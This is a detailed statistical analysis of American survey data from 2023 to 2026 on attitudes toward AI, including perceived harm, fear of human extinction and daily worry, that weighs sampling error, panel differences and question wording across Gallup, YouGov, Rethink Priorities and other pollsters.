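Pew measured the belief that AI had been overrated only after 2024. In June 2025, Kennedy and colleagues found that, based on everything they had heard or read, 36% of respondents thought AI had been made a smaller deal than it really is, and 21% a bigger one. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Opinion may have been different in the summer of 2024, but none of Pew's surveys shows that the public had dismissed AI.

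### Gallup's measure of harm

Gallup asks people whether, in their opinion, artificial intelligence does more harm than good, equal amounts of harm and good, or more good than harm. Gallup recruits its panel at random by telephone and post, and the members answer online. The survey covers attitudes to business in general and is separate from Gallup's polls on the country's most important problem, which measure salience.

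Gallup (2023) first asked about harm in May 2023. The later figures are from Gallup (2024), Gallup (2025) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

| Interviews | More harm than good | Equal harm and good | More good than harm | AI will reduce US jobs | Trust businesses to use AI responsibly ("some" or "a lot") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 May 2023 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 75% | 21% |
| 29 April–6 May 2024 | 31% | 56% | 13% | 75% | 23% |
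| 5–12 May 2025 | 31% | 57% | 12% | 73% | 31% |
| 2026 | 39% | 52% | 9% | 79% | 27% |

The first survey had 5,458 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points. The second had 5,835 and a margin of 2.1. Both margins include the design effect. They apply to percentages near 50%, so the margins for 40% and 31% are slightly smaller, and combining those gives a margin of about 2.6 points for the change. The fall in 2024 was therefore between about 6.4 and 11.6 points, which is too large to be explained by chance.

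The second margin of error is odd, because a larger sample should have a smaller margin unless the pollster has to weight it more heavily. The two margins imply a design effect of about 1.8 in 2023 and 2.7 in 2024, so the people who answered in 2024 probably resembled the population less closely before weighting. If weighting did not fully correct for this, the figure for harm could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because a sample with too many people who favor business or technology should have shifted other answers as well. In both years, 63% thought that business had a positive impact on people's lives, and the share who expected AI to reduce jobs did not change either.

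A bigger weakness is that Gallup has no earlier reading on harm to compare with the 40%, which comes from interviews in the weeks between the open letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction. That figure may have been a temporary peak. Pew's figures for 2021 and 2022 show that concern had just risen quickly, although in Pew's surveys it stayed at the new level.

The timing of the surveys also counts against one version of the fatigue hypothesis. Much of the business press's pessimism about AI's progress and profits appeared in August 2024, but Gallup had finished the interviews that showed the fall on 6 May. Pew surveyed people in mid-August, when the disappointment should have been strongest, and found almost no change. HR Dive dates Gallup's report on AI to 28 August, so readers could easily have mistaken a spring result for a sign of the summer's mood. People may have begun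 to think that progress was slowing before May, but Gallup did not ask about that.

### Who stopped seeing more harm than good

The "more harm" group shrank by nine points, while the middle group grew by six and the "more good" group by three. Gallup's published figures don't track individuals, but the net movement was mostly from a negative opinion to a mixed one. Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* describes the public in 2024 as "still firmly wary" of how AI is being used.

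Both surveys offer a middle answer, but their results still disagree when those answers are excluded. Among people who took a side, the share choosing harm in Gallup's survey fell from 80% in 2023 to about 70% in 2024, while the share mainly concerned in Pew's went from about 84% to 82%.

In Gallup's figures, the share of adults who saw more harm than good in AI fell by at least seven points in every age group over 30, but only from 30% to 27% among those under 30. Among 45- to 59-year-olds, it fell from 47% to 34%. If about one adult in five is under 30, the older groups account for more than nine-tenths of the total fall.

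Among adults under 30, both concern in Pew's survey and perceived harm in Gallup's fell by three points in 2024. Older adults became slightly less concerned in Pew's survey, but much less likely in Gallup's to say AI does more harm than good. Any explanation of the gap between the surveys has to apply to people over 30 and should not apply to younger adults.

Pew's and Gallup's results for young adults continued to agree after 2024. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who saw more harm than good from AI rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. In Pew's, the share of that age group who were mainly concerned rose by eight points in each of those years. Gallup also cites its research with the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures, which found that Generation Z adults had become more negative about AI even as they adopted it.

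This makes Gallup's totals for 2025 and 2026 misleading if taken alone. The share of all adults who saw more harm than good stayed at 31% in 2025 while the share among young adults rose nine points, so the share among adults over 30 must have kept falling. On the same assumption about group sizes, that share was roughly 42% in 2023, 32% in 2024, 30% in 2025 and 37% in 2026. The 2026 total of 39% nearly matches the 40% of 2023, but the share among adults over 30 had reversed only a little more than half of its earlier fall, while young adults, previously the least negative group, had become much more negative than average.

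The eight-point rise in 2026 is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the 2026 sample was about as large as the 2025 sample of 3,007 people, the margin of error for the change would be just under four points.

### What did not ease in Gallup's survey

Gallup also asks how AI will affect "the total number of jobs in the United States" over the next ten years. In both 2023 and 2024, 75% expected it to reduce the number. The margin of error for the change is about 2.4 points, which rules out a fall close to the size of the one in perceived harm. Even among the few people who thought in 2024 that AI did more good than harm, 59% expected it to reduce jobs, compared with 88% of those who thought it did more harm.

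This Gallup figure is higher than Pew's 64% for the same year, mostly because Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Among Pew's respondents, excluding those who were unsure or gave no answer, 77% expected fewer jobs. Pew also asked about the next 20 years and Gallup about the next ten, but this seems to have made little difference.

The strongest distrust of businesses' use of AI eased in 2024, though overall distrust barely changed. In 2023, 79% of Americans trusted businesses "not much" or "not at all" to use AI responsibly, compared with 77% in 2024, a change within its margin of error of about 2.3 points. But the share who answered "not at all" fell from 38% to 33%, a drop nearly twice its margin of error, while the share who answered "not much" grew from 41% to 44%. In 2025, the "not at all" share fell to 28% and the combined share to 69%. Trust declined again in 2026,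 most sharply among adults under 30, whose "not at all" share rose from 29% to 41%.

In the shifts from "not at all" to "not much" and from "more harm" to "equal harm and good", people gave up the most negative answer for a milder one, without becoming positive. This softening of opinion is the best support for the fatigue hypothesis in either series, although it doesn't show what caused the change.

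Gallup has also asked about particular uses of AI, but comparable figures start in 2024. That spring, 85% of adults were somewhat or extremely concerned about the use of AI in hiring decisions, 83% about AI driving vehicles and 80% about AI recommending medical advice. A year later each figure was two points lower, which is within the margin of error. Two-thirds of adults in 2024 were concerned about AI helping with homework, the lowest share for any of the six uses in the survey.

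When Bentley University announced the 2024 results, Stephanie Marken of Gallup attributed the fall in perceived harm to Americans' growing familiarity with AI. In Gallup's data, people who know more about AI tend to be less concerned. But among the 9% who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, 31% saw more harm than good, the same share as in the public as a whole. The main difference was that 22% of them saw more good than harm, compared with 13% of the public.

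Familiarity kept growing after that, but opinion did not keep improving. From 2024 to 2026, the share who considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable rose from 64% to 70%, while the share who saw more harm than good went back up by eight points. People also came to think better of AI's abilities. In May 2023, about two-thirds of Americans thought that AI was worse than humans at driving, at giving medical advice and at recommending whom to hire (PR Newswire, 2023). By 2026, that share had dropped by seven points for driving and five for medical advice but had not changed for hiring.

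## YouGov: fear of human extinction fell through 2024 and then rose

In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. The share had fallen to 36% by December 2024 and was 45% in spring 2026. Pew found no such swing in general concern, and YouGov's figures look more like Gallup's on harm. The fall is too large to be sampling error, but YouGov moved the question from short polls to long surveys partway through, and the best-measured part of the fall happened in 2023.

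### Seven readings of the extinction question

YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) was a one-day poll on 3 April, twelve days after the date on the letter calling for a pause. YouGov asked the same question in another daily poll that November. The later figures come from longer YouGov surveys about AI: one from March 2024, one from December 2024, two compared in YouGov (2025), and *AI* (2026). YouGov published all of these in its own name, unlike the polls it runs for clients such as the AI Policy Institute.

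| Interviews | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned | Change since previous reading (points) | Margin of error for the change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% | – | – |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% | −3 | 2.9 |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 adult citizens | 39% | −4 | 4.7 |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adult citizens | 36% | −3 | 5.2 |
| March 2025 | about 1,100 (assumed) | 37% | +1 | 5.2 |
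| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% | +6 | 5.2 |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% | +2 | 5.3 |

The margins of error account for weighting. In the 2026 survey, YouGov's weights had a mean of one and a standard deviation of 0.809, so the design effect (one plus the square of the standard deviation) was about 1.65. That gives a margin of 3.8 points for a single percentage, which matches the margin YouGov reports. The table assumes the same design effect for every reading. The margins are only a rough guide because YouGov's panel is opt-in.

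Only two of the six changes in the table exceed their margins of error: the fall from April to November 2023 and the rise from March to June 2025. Both do so by less than a point, which rounding alone could explain. Measured concern fell by three points between the two 2024 surveys, but the interval runs from a fall of eight points to a rise of two, so these two surveys alone can't show whether concern fell or held steady during 2024.

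The changes are clearer over longer periods. Concern fell by ten points from April 2023 to December 2024, with a margin of error of 3.7 points, so the fall was between about six and 14 points. From November 2023 to December 2024, the closest match to the calendar year, it fell by seven points, with a margin of 4.6. From then to the spring of 2026 it rose by nine points, well outside the margin of 5.2. The net change over the three years was one point, which could easily be chance.

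The share who were very concerned also fell, from 19% in April 2023 to 15% in March 2024, and then rose to 18% in 2026.

### Comparing the polls of 2023 with the later surveys

The sampling margins don't account for changes to the survey itself. YouGov changed several features of the survey between November 2023 and March 2024, and each change could have affected the result.

One change was that YouGov began surveying only adult citizens instead of all adults. Noncitizens make up fewer than one in ten American adults. Even if they were 20 points more likely than citizens to be worried, leaving them out would lower the worried share by less than two points.

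The weighting matters even less. YouGov's target for the share of Republicans was 28% in a survey of citizens in April 2023, 31% in March 2024 and 32% in December 2024, when it also began to weight by vote in that year's presidential election. This could change the result only if the two political sides differed in their fear of extinction. They hardly did in 2023, when 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. With a three-point gap, moving 4% of respondents from one side to the other would change the total by about a tenth of a point.

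The questions asked before the one about extinction are a more serious problem. In the poll of 3 April 2023, people had just been asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and then about a pause in AI development, in a question that mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". That could have frightened some of them. In the 2026 survey, the extinction question is the last of 30 that YouGov published, after others about jobs, deepfakes and the military's use of deadly force.

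YouGov had tested much of this within days of the first poll. After readers criticised that poll, YouGov surveyed 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April 2023 and moved the pause question after the extinction question. It dropped the question about AI's intelligence, asked first about the end of humanity in general, and listed AI among nine possible causes. It also let people say that AI could not possibly cause extinction, which 10% did, and asked only the others how concerned they were. The total was again 46%.

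The margin for the difference between those two polls is about four points, so the comparison could have missed a smaller effect of the new format. If the format did lower the figure by four points, six points of the fall to December 2024 would remain, still more than the sampling margin of 3.7. Comparing the second April poll with December 2024, both surveys of citizens, also gives a fall of ten points, with a margin of 5.4. The change of format is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall, though it may explain a good part of it.

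Unsure respondents made up 13% of the sample in April 2023 and 11% in November, but about 17% in March 2024 and 18% in 2026, perhaps because people tire towards the end of a long survey. If the extra unsure respondents would otherwise have split like everyone else, they lowered the share who were concerned without anyone becoming less concerned. Among people who gave an opinion, 53% were concerned in April 2023, 48% in November 2023 and 47% in March 2024, so the apparent four-point fall between November and March shrinks to about one point.

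The fall from April to November 2023, by contrast, becomes larger. Both were daily polls of adults, and the share who were "not at all concerned" rose from 17% to 23%, more than twice the margin of error for that change. YouGov may have put different questions first in November, but its April experiment suggests that question order matters little. Fear of extinction had probably begun to ease months before commentators said in 2024 that it was fading. The April reading may also have been a temporary high, since YouGov first asked the question after the pause letter appeared.

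The evidence for the rest of 2024 is thinner. If 17% were unsure in December as well, concern among people with an opinion fell from 47% in March to 43%, a change within its margin of error.

### Expected effects on society

Another YouGov question shows a clear change within 2024. In March, 42% expected AI to have negative effects on society and 27% expected positive ones. In December, 34% expected negative effects and 35% positive ones. Both changes were eight points, with margins of error of about five points. The population and type of survey were the same, so this is firmer evidence about 2024 than the extinction series.

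The new optimism did not last, and the negative share rose to 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June. It was 46% in spring 2026. The positive share was 26% in both June 2025 and January 2026, according to YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), and rose to 31% that spring.

This question resembles Gallup's net-harm question, and its results help explain why Gallup found no movement between May 2024 and May 2025. YouGov's figures for the nearest months were also nearly identical, at 42% in March 2024 and 41% in April 2025. A survey held each spring would have missed a dip in the winter between.

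In June 2023, YouGov found that 35% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, but this figure probably comes from a different question than the later ones. That survey asked about the overall effects of several technologies, not about what AI would do in future. YouGov's article on its March 2024 survey compares the 35% with that month's 42%, which makes pessimism appear to have grown by seven points.

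The closest match to the June 2023 question is a second question in the December 2024 survey, which asked about the effects of the internet, smartphones and AI. In that question, 28% thought AI had had a negative effect, down seven points from 35% in June 2023. This is the opposite of what YouGov's comparison suggests. Comparing these two questions is more sensible because both concern effects already felt and both place AI among other technologies. The choice of question matters, since the same people in December 2024 gave 28% on one question and 34% on the other. The wording of the two matched questions may still not be identical, so the fall from 35% to 28% is weak evidence.

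Later versions of the question about AI's effects so far also drew more negative answers. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August survey, 44% thought AI had had a negative impact on American society and 24% a positive one. That survey offered "no real impact" as an answer, so its results aren't exactly comparable with the earlier ones.

The answer options also affect results on questions about the future. In March 2026, YouGov's weekly poll with The Economist (YouGov, 2026) included the option that AI's effects would be equally positive and negative, and 27% chose it. In that poll, 16% expected mostly or entirely positive effects, about half the positive share in the other YouGov survey a few weeks later. The negative shares were almost the same, at 47% and 46%.

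### The low readings of December 2024

The December 2024 survey has the lowest reading in both the extinction series and the society series. Its readings on nearly every other measure were also low.

| Share of respondents | March 2024 | December 2024 | June 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 39% | 36% | 43% | 45% |
| Expect negative effects on society | 42% | 34% | 47% | 46% |
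| Have little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions | 62% | 58% | 67% | 64% |
| Have little or no trust in AI to make unbiased decisions | 55% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| Have little or no trust in AI to give accurate information | 45% | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Workers concerned about losing their job or having their hours or pay cut | 35% | 28% | 35% | 36% |

Between March and December 2024, the share of respondents expecting AI to have a negative effect on their own lives also fell, from 27% to 22%, and the share expecting a negative effect on the economy fell from 33% to 27%.

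The same 1,110 people gave all the answers, so the many falls aren't independent evidence of a change in mood. If the sample happened to include too many people who like AI, every line in the table would fall. The interviews also began about three weeks after a presidential election and ran over Thanksgiving, so the people who answered, or their mood, may have been unusual.

YouGov's December 2024 sample does not seem to have contained far too many AI users. In that sample, 59% of people had ever used AI tools, which fits a steady increase from 51% in March 2024 to 65% by the spring of 2026.

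The March 2025 survey is a better check because it used a new sample. Concern about extinction was still only 37%, so the low December figure was probably not a fluke. On other questions, opinion was already back near its level of a year earlier, with 40% expecting negative effects on society and 43% having little or no trust in AI's accuracy. The dip on those questions appears only in the December survey. It may have been real but brief, or partly due to who happened to take part.

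A dip like this is easy to miss, as the figures for workers show. In June 2025, YouGov described workers' concern about their own jobs as steady, citing 35% in July 2023, 35% in March 2024, 34% in August 2024 and 35% in June 2025. It left out December 2024, when the figure was 28%. The description is fair for the period as a whole, and the dip could be chance, since roughly half of each sample is employed and the margin of error for a change is therefore about seven points. These surveys give no sign that workers grew less afraid for their own jobs between July 2023 and August 2024, when fear of extinction was declining.

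Workers' expectations about jobs did not always move with fear of extinction, so a single rise or fall in the public's mood about AI cannot explain both. In August 2024, 48% of workers thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry. That share fell to 31% in June 2025, when fear of extinction had jumped, and rose to 41% in the spring of 2026. These changes are larger than the margins of error, even with samples of about 500 workers.

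YouGov also asked people to choose words describing how they felt about advances in AI. "Cautious" was the most common choice each time, at 54% in March 2024, 53% in December and 54% in 2026. The share choosing "concerned" went from 49% to 46% to 47%, with all changes within the margin of error. Pew's question also measures a general attitude, and its figures also barely changed. Excitement in YouGov's surveys was less stable, falling from 24% in December 2024 to 16% in 2026, about twice the margin of error for that change.

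### Who became more worried after 2024

YouGov measured the rise after December 2024 more consistently than the earlier fall, using long surveys of citizens and nearly the same weights. The 2026 survey also produced figures similar to those of June 2025, so the high readings were not confined to one sample. In both surveys, 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, up from 58% in March 2025. Strong concern about people depending too much on technology rose from 45% in March 2025 to 50% in June, and was 49% in 2026.

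Most of the change in fear of extinction seems to have come from liberals. YouGov found that 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. These figures cover only the start and end of the period, so concern among conservatives may have dipped in 2024 and recovered.

The two parties also differed widely that month on the broader question of how serious AI's risks are. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called them very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Pew also found concern growing among Democrats and shrinking among Republicans after 2023.

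The rise in pessimism about AI's effects on society came overwhelmingly from adults under 65. In December 2024, 31% of them expected negative effects, compared with 48% of people aged 65 and over. In the 2026 survey, every age group under 65 was between 41% and 49%, while the oldest group was at 44%, within the margin of error of its earlier level.

### Two meanings of "how concerned"

People who say they are "very concerned" about the possibility of extinction may think it is likely, or they may think it would be terrible however small the chance. The extinction question does not separate these views, so the 46% who said they were concerned did not necessarily all expect AI to end humanity.

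YouGov's second poll of April 2023 asked about likelihood separately from concern. The answers were similar for AI, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity and 46% concerned that it would. The gap was larger for an act of God, which 62% called likely but only 42% were concerned about. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about extinction by alien invasion, which suggests that some people readily say they are concerned.

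Questions that force people to compare risks, or that ask only about likelihood, produce lower numbers. In August 2025, YouGov asked people to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and 16% picked robots or AI, while 22% picked an asteroid. Two months earlier, 43% had been concerned about extinction by AI. In a poll of registered voters that summer, 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

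Naming a cause can also raise concern. In April 2023, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the error of treating a specific event as more probable than a broader one that includes it. Something similar may have happened in 2026. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) surveyed 2,177 citizens in February and early March and reported that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A month later, 45% were concerned that AI, which is itself a technology, would do so, although the difference is within the margin of error.

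All this makes any single reading a poor estimate of how many people expect a catastrophe. The trend is more reliable, because few people are likely to have changed their minds between 2023 and 2024 about how bad extinction would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of respondents always answer based on how bad extinction would be and always say they are concerned, while the other 70% answer based on how likely it is. A total of 46% would mean that about 23% of the second group is concerned, and a total of 36% would mean that about 9% is. The totals would therefore overstate concern about the likelihood of extinction, and their ten-point fall would understate the 14-point fall among people judging likelihood.

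This works only if the mix of meanings stays the same. If the group answering about badness shrank from 30% to 20% of respondents, and 23% of the others were still concerned, the total would fall from 46% to about 38% without anyone finding extinction less likely. News coverage or the preceding questions could cause such a shift. In April 2023, the total stayed at 46% when a poll asked people how likely extinction was before asking how concerned they were, so the meaning does not seem to change with every change in question order. But that experiment compared two polls taken about a week apart, so it cannot show whether people still understood the question the same way 20 months later.

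## Surveys by research and advocacy groups

Rethink Priorities, the AI Policy Institute and the Sentience Institute all have an interest in how the public sees AI, and each surveyed Americans about it before and after the middle of 2024. Two of their series seem to conflict. In one, worry about AI in daily life rose between the spring of 2023 and the summer of 2024, while in the other, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI fell by 12 points between July 2023 and January 2025. In both series, the later respondents came from different panels than the earlier ones. The Sentience Institute gave one survey to two sets of respondents at the same time, which helps to show how much a change of panel matters.

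### Rethink Priorities' question about daily worry

Rethink Priorities is a non-profit think tank that does research for charities and funders, many of them part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its *Pulse* survey questioned 4,890 American adults between July and September 2024. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on AI risk, paid for the survey. Most of the questions were about charitable giving. People did not know the subject when they agreed to take part, so those with strong views on AI had no special reason to join.

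The question about worry dates from April 2023, when Rethink Priorities set out to check YouGov's first poll on extinction. Rethink Priorities noted that "how concerned" was ambiguous and asked instead how much people worry, in their daily lives, about AI's negative effects on them and on society. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but seldom thinks about it can truthfully answer "only a little bit", so the question measures concern but also, to some extent, salience. The Existential Risk Observatory's open question and the Seismic Foundation's ranking of problems come closer to measuring salience alone.

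| Interviews | Respondents | Not at all | Only a little bit | A fair amount | A lot or nearly all the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 2,444 | 27% | 44% | 21% | about 7% |
| 2–3 June 2023 | 2,407 | 24% | 44% | 24% | 8% |
| July–September 2024 | 4,890 | 19% | 41% | 27% | 14% |
| February–April 2025 | about 5,600 | 19% | 37% | 29% | 15% |

The 14% in 2024 consists of 11% who worried a lot and 3% who worried nearly all the time. In April 2023, fewer than 1% chose "nearly all the time".

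The share who worried at least a fair amount rose from 28% in April 2023 to 32% that June, about 40% in 2024 and 44% in early 2025. Rethink Priorities thought the small rise from April to June 2023 might not reflect a real change, but the samples were too large for sampling error to explain the rise of about 12 points from April 2023 to 2024. In 2024, six people in ten still worried only a little bit or not at all.

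Rethink Priorities suggested that people were growing more worried because they were using tools such as ChatGPT more and seeing more coverage of AI's dangers. This explanation was a guess. In reply to a reader of Jamie Elsey and David Moss's *Pulse 2024* (2024), Moss said the surveys had not directly examined the cause. He added that the team had wanted to run Pulse every month, which would have let them measure reactions to events such as the release of a new model, but funding changes had reduced it to once a quarter.

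Rethink Priorities ran its next survey in February 2025, later than expected. It asked again about some of the statements on AI from 2024 and found almost the same level of agreement. On a scale from −3 to +3, average agreement was 1.2 for the statement that AI poses a significant danger and −0.3 for the statement that its development should speed up. Support for speeding up had grown very slightly. Rethink planned a third survey for later in 2025 to see whether worry was levelling off, but no results from it seem to be public as of early December 2026.

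### What a probability of superiority means

Rethink sums up each change in worry as a probability of superiority, which is the chance that a randomly chosen respondent from the later survey reports more worry than one from the earlier survey, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means neither group tends to worry more. A value of 1 would mean everyone in the later survey was more worried than everyone in the earlier one.

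Suppose that in 2023 one person answers "not at all", one "only a little bit" and one "a fair amount", and that in 2024 two people answer "only a little bit" and one "a fair amount". There are nine ways to pair a person from 2024 with a person from 2023. The person from 2024 is more worried in four pairs, equally worried in three and less worried in two. Counting each tie as half a pair, the probability of superiority is (4 + 1.5)/9, or about 0.61.

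Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey scored 0.58 against its April 2023 survey and 0.56 against June 2023. The 0.58 can be checked using the shares in the table. If one person is drawn at random from each survey, the person from 2024 is more worried 43% of the time, less worried 28% of the time, and equally worried 29% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives about 0.58. The early 2025 survey scored 0.59 against April 2023 and 0.57 against June 2023, but only 0.51 against 2024, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.52. Worry had therefore risen by very little, if at all, since the previous summer.

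Rethink Priorities misread these numbers in its report on the 2025 survey. It took 0.57 and 0.59 to mean that 57% to 59% of adults would report more worry in 2025 than they would have in 2023. But the statistic compares answers from different people, so it cannot show how many individuals changed. In the three-person example, the 0.61 would be the same if the same three people had answered both times and only one had changed their answer, from "not at all" to "only a little bit".

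The actual shares are consistent with anywhere from about 15% to about 71% of adults having become more worried between April 2023 and early 2025. The share would be about 15% if nobody became less worried, and about 71% if the remaining 29% all did.

### The Sentience Institute's survey and its two panels

The other problem with Rethink's comparison is that the respondents came from different sources in the two years. In 2023 Rethink used Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, often academic ones. In 2024 it used CloudResearch, a company that finds respondents through several online panels. Both sources are opt-in. Rethink adjusted its results to match the population on age, sex, race, income, education, party and location, but the Sentience Institute has shown that such adjustments may not be enough.

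The Sentience Institute is a research organisation interested in whether people will come to care about the welfare of AI systems, especially any that might be sentient. Neither its 2023 report nor its later panel comparison names an outside funder. The institute has no obvious reason to make AI look frightening. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) suggested that more attention to AI's risks might make people less willing to protect sentient machines.

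The Institute ran the survey in 2021, in April and May 2023 with 1,169 adults, and in November and December 2024. Perceived threat, a score that combines several questions about whether AI may harm people, rose significantly between 2021 and 2023. After correcting for the number of tests, Pauketat and colleagues found significant changes in only nine of the 93 measures they compared, so the rise was not part of a general shift in the answers. The rise fits the jump in concern that Pew recorded over roughly the same period.

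*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares two samples from the 2024 survey. One had 1,099 adults from the usual sources, a group of panels that includes Ipsos and Dynata, and the other had 1,510 adults recruited through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option. Even after weighting, the two samples differed significantly on 82% of the items. Perceived threat averaged 4.72 on the usual panels and 4.47 on Prolific before weighting, and weighting widened the gap to 0.30.

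Support for a ban on developing sentient AI shows how changing survey panels could distort a trend. The Institute reported support of 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023. In late 2024, it found 66% on its usual panels and 57% on Prolific. Had it kept only the Prolific sample that year, support would have appeared to fall by five points, suggesting that alarm had peaked in 2023. That false fall would have exceeded the margin of error of about four points, while the four-point rise on the usual panels does not clearly exceed it.

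Prolific's respondents were much more familiar with AI. Of those on Prolific, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% on the usual panels, and 31% worked with AI, compared with 19%. They were also more liberal and less religious. These differences do not explain the gap in perceived threat, so a researcher could not remove it by correcting for them. Together, the characteristics that Pauketat and colleagues examined would predict slightly more fear on Prolific, but respondents there reported less, so the two groups must also differ in some way that the researchers did not measure.

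Two respectable sources disagreed within the same few weeks, which is enough to distort any trend that switches between them. The disagreement does not prove that Prolific's results are wrong. The usual panels also consist of volunteers, and they are "nationally representative" in the sense that the sample matches the census on six characteristics.

The Institute's trend is less prone to this problem because the Institute used the same group of panels throughout. Its late 2024 survey overlapped with the YouGov survey in which fear of extinction was lowest, yet support for a ban on sentient AI was no lower than in 2023. People can support such a ban for reasons other than fear, including concern for the machines. Pauketat and colleagues plotted perceived threat for all three years but advised readers to interpret the trends with caution.

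### Whether the change of panel produced Rethink's rise

If people on Prolific find AI less threatening than others do, Rethink's move away from Prolific should have raised measured worry, and it did rise.

The Sentience Institute's results also give a rough idea of the size of the difference between panels. Judging by the standard error that Pauketat and colleagues report, scores for perceived threat had a standard deviation of about 1.8. If scores on both panels follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.30 corresponds to a probability of superiority of about 0.55, with a plausible range from 0.53 to 0.57. A survey of Prolific and the other panels in the same month could therefore have found a difference nearly as large as the 0.56 that Rethink found between June 2023 and the summer of 2024.

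The two cases differ in what was measured, perceived threat or daily worry, and in where respondents came from, CloudResearch or the group of panels that the Sentience Institute used. Subtracting one figure from the other would therefore not give the real change.

Rethink Priorities' Prolific respondents may have been unusually relaxed about AI in 2023. In April, 48% of them expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected more harm than good. Gallup's figures a few weeks later were 10% and 40%, and Monmouth University's in January were 9% and 41%. Differences in the questions may explain part of the gap. Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which sounds more sinister. Rethink offered more answer options, which may have drawn some people out of the middle. But that should have raised both shares, and the share expecting more harm was lower on Prolific than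 in either of the other polls.

The quality of the respondents also differed. Rethink dropped only 3% or 4% of the roughly 2,500 people in each of the 2023 polls before its analysis. In 2024, it lost 39% of respondents, going from the 8,034 who began the survey to 4,890. Some quit, but most of the others failed attention checks or looked like bots, duplicates or frauds. A few careless people probably remained in the sample. Because most genuine answers are at the low end of the scale, people who click at random would raise the average. If one in ten of those remaining had clicked at random, the share worrying at least a fair amount would have risen from 28% to about 31%, and the most extreme answer, "nearly all the time", would have gained about two points. That could account for much of the growth in the most extreme answer but only a quarter of the total rise.

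The rise in worry may be real, but its size is doubtful. The case that worry fell is even weaker. Worry could have fallen only if the change of panel added more to the measured level than the entire increase Rethink found. That could have hidden a small fall, because the panels may differ more on daily worry than on perceived threat, but nothing in Rethink's figures suggests a fall.

### The AI Policy Institute's polls

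Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) in 2023 to campaign for policies against catastrophic risks from AI. Its launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, explained its polling by citing a need to "gauge and shape public opinion" and to "pressure lawmakers to take action". The announcement did not name any funders.

YouGov conducted the first poll for AIPI, surveying 1,001 voters on 18–21 July 2023. According to the announcement's headline summary, 83% believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, but its list of findings gives 86%. The poll also found that 76% thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

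Both questions asked only what AI "could" do. A month earlier, Rethink Priorities had asked people for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated that 13% of adults would answer exactly zero, so the other 87% could truthfully say that AI might do it. But the most common answer was about 1%, and half of adults would say about 15% or less. AIPI's figures are therefore believable as a count of people who do not rule out a disaster, but they are weak evidence of how many expect one.

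The 83% figure from 2023 has stayed in use for too long. Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* repeated it in 2024 in an article about a newer AIPI poll, where readers would naturally take it as current. In November 2026 the AI Policy Institute still displayed it on its home page, without a date. The page also put the share of people who want to slow AI down at 82%, while the 2023 announcement gives 72%. Someone who compared the 83% on the home page with the 2023 poll would conclude that opinion had not changed, when both figures come from the same survey of 1,001 voters.

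The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) repeated one general question about concern. In *AIPI Toplines* (2025), it asked whether people were "more excited about growth in artificial intelligence or more concerned". Respondents could say they were mostly or somewhat excited, mostly or somewhat concerned, or "totally neutral". AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a later result for the same question.

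| Interviews | Respondents | More concerned | More excited | Neutral, unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 voters (YouGov) | 62% | 21% | 17% |
| 19–21 January 2025 | 1,228 people (web panels) | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters (Cint web panels) | 56% | 18% | 25% |

Taken at face value, this is good evidence for the fatigue hypothesis. Concern fell by 12 points over a period that includes all of 2024, with a margin of error of about five points. It then partly recovered, much as it did in YouGov's extinction series. Among respondents who took a side, the concerned share fell from 75% to 67%, then rose to 76%.

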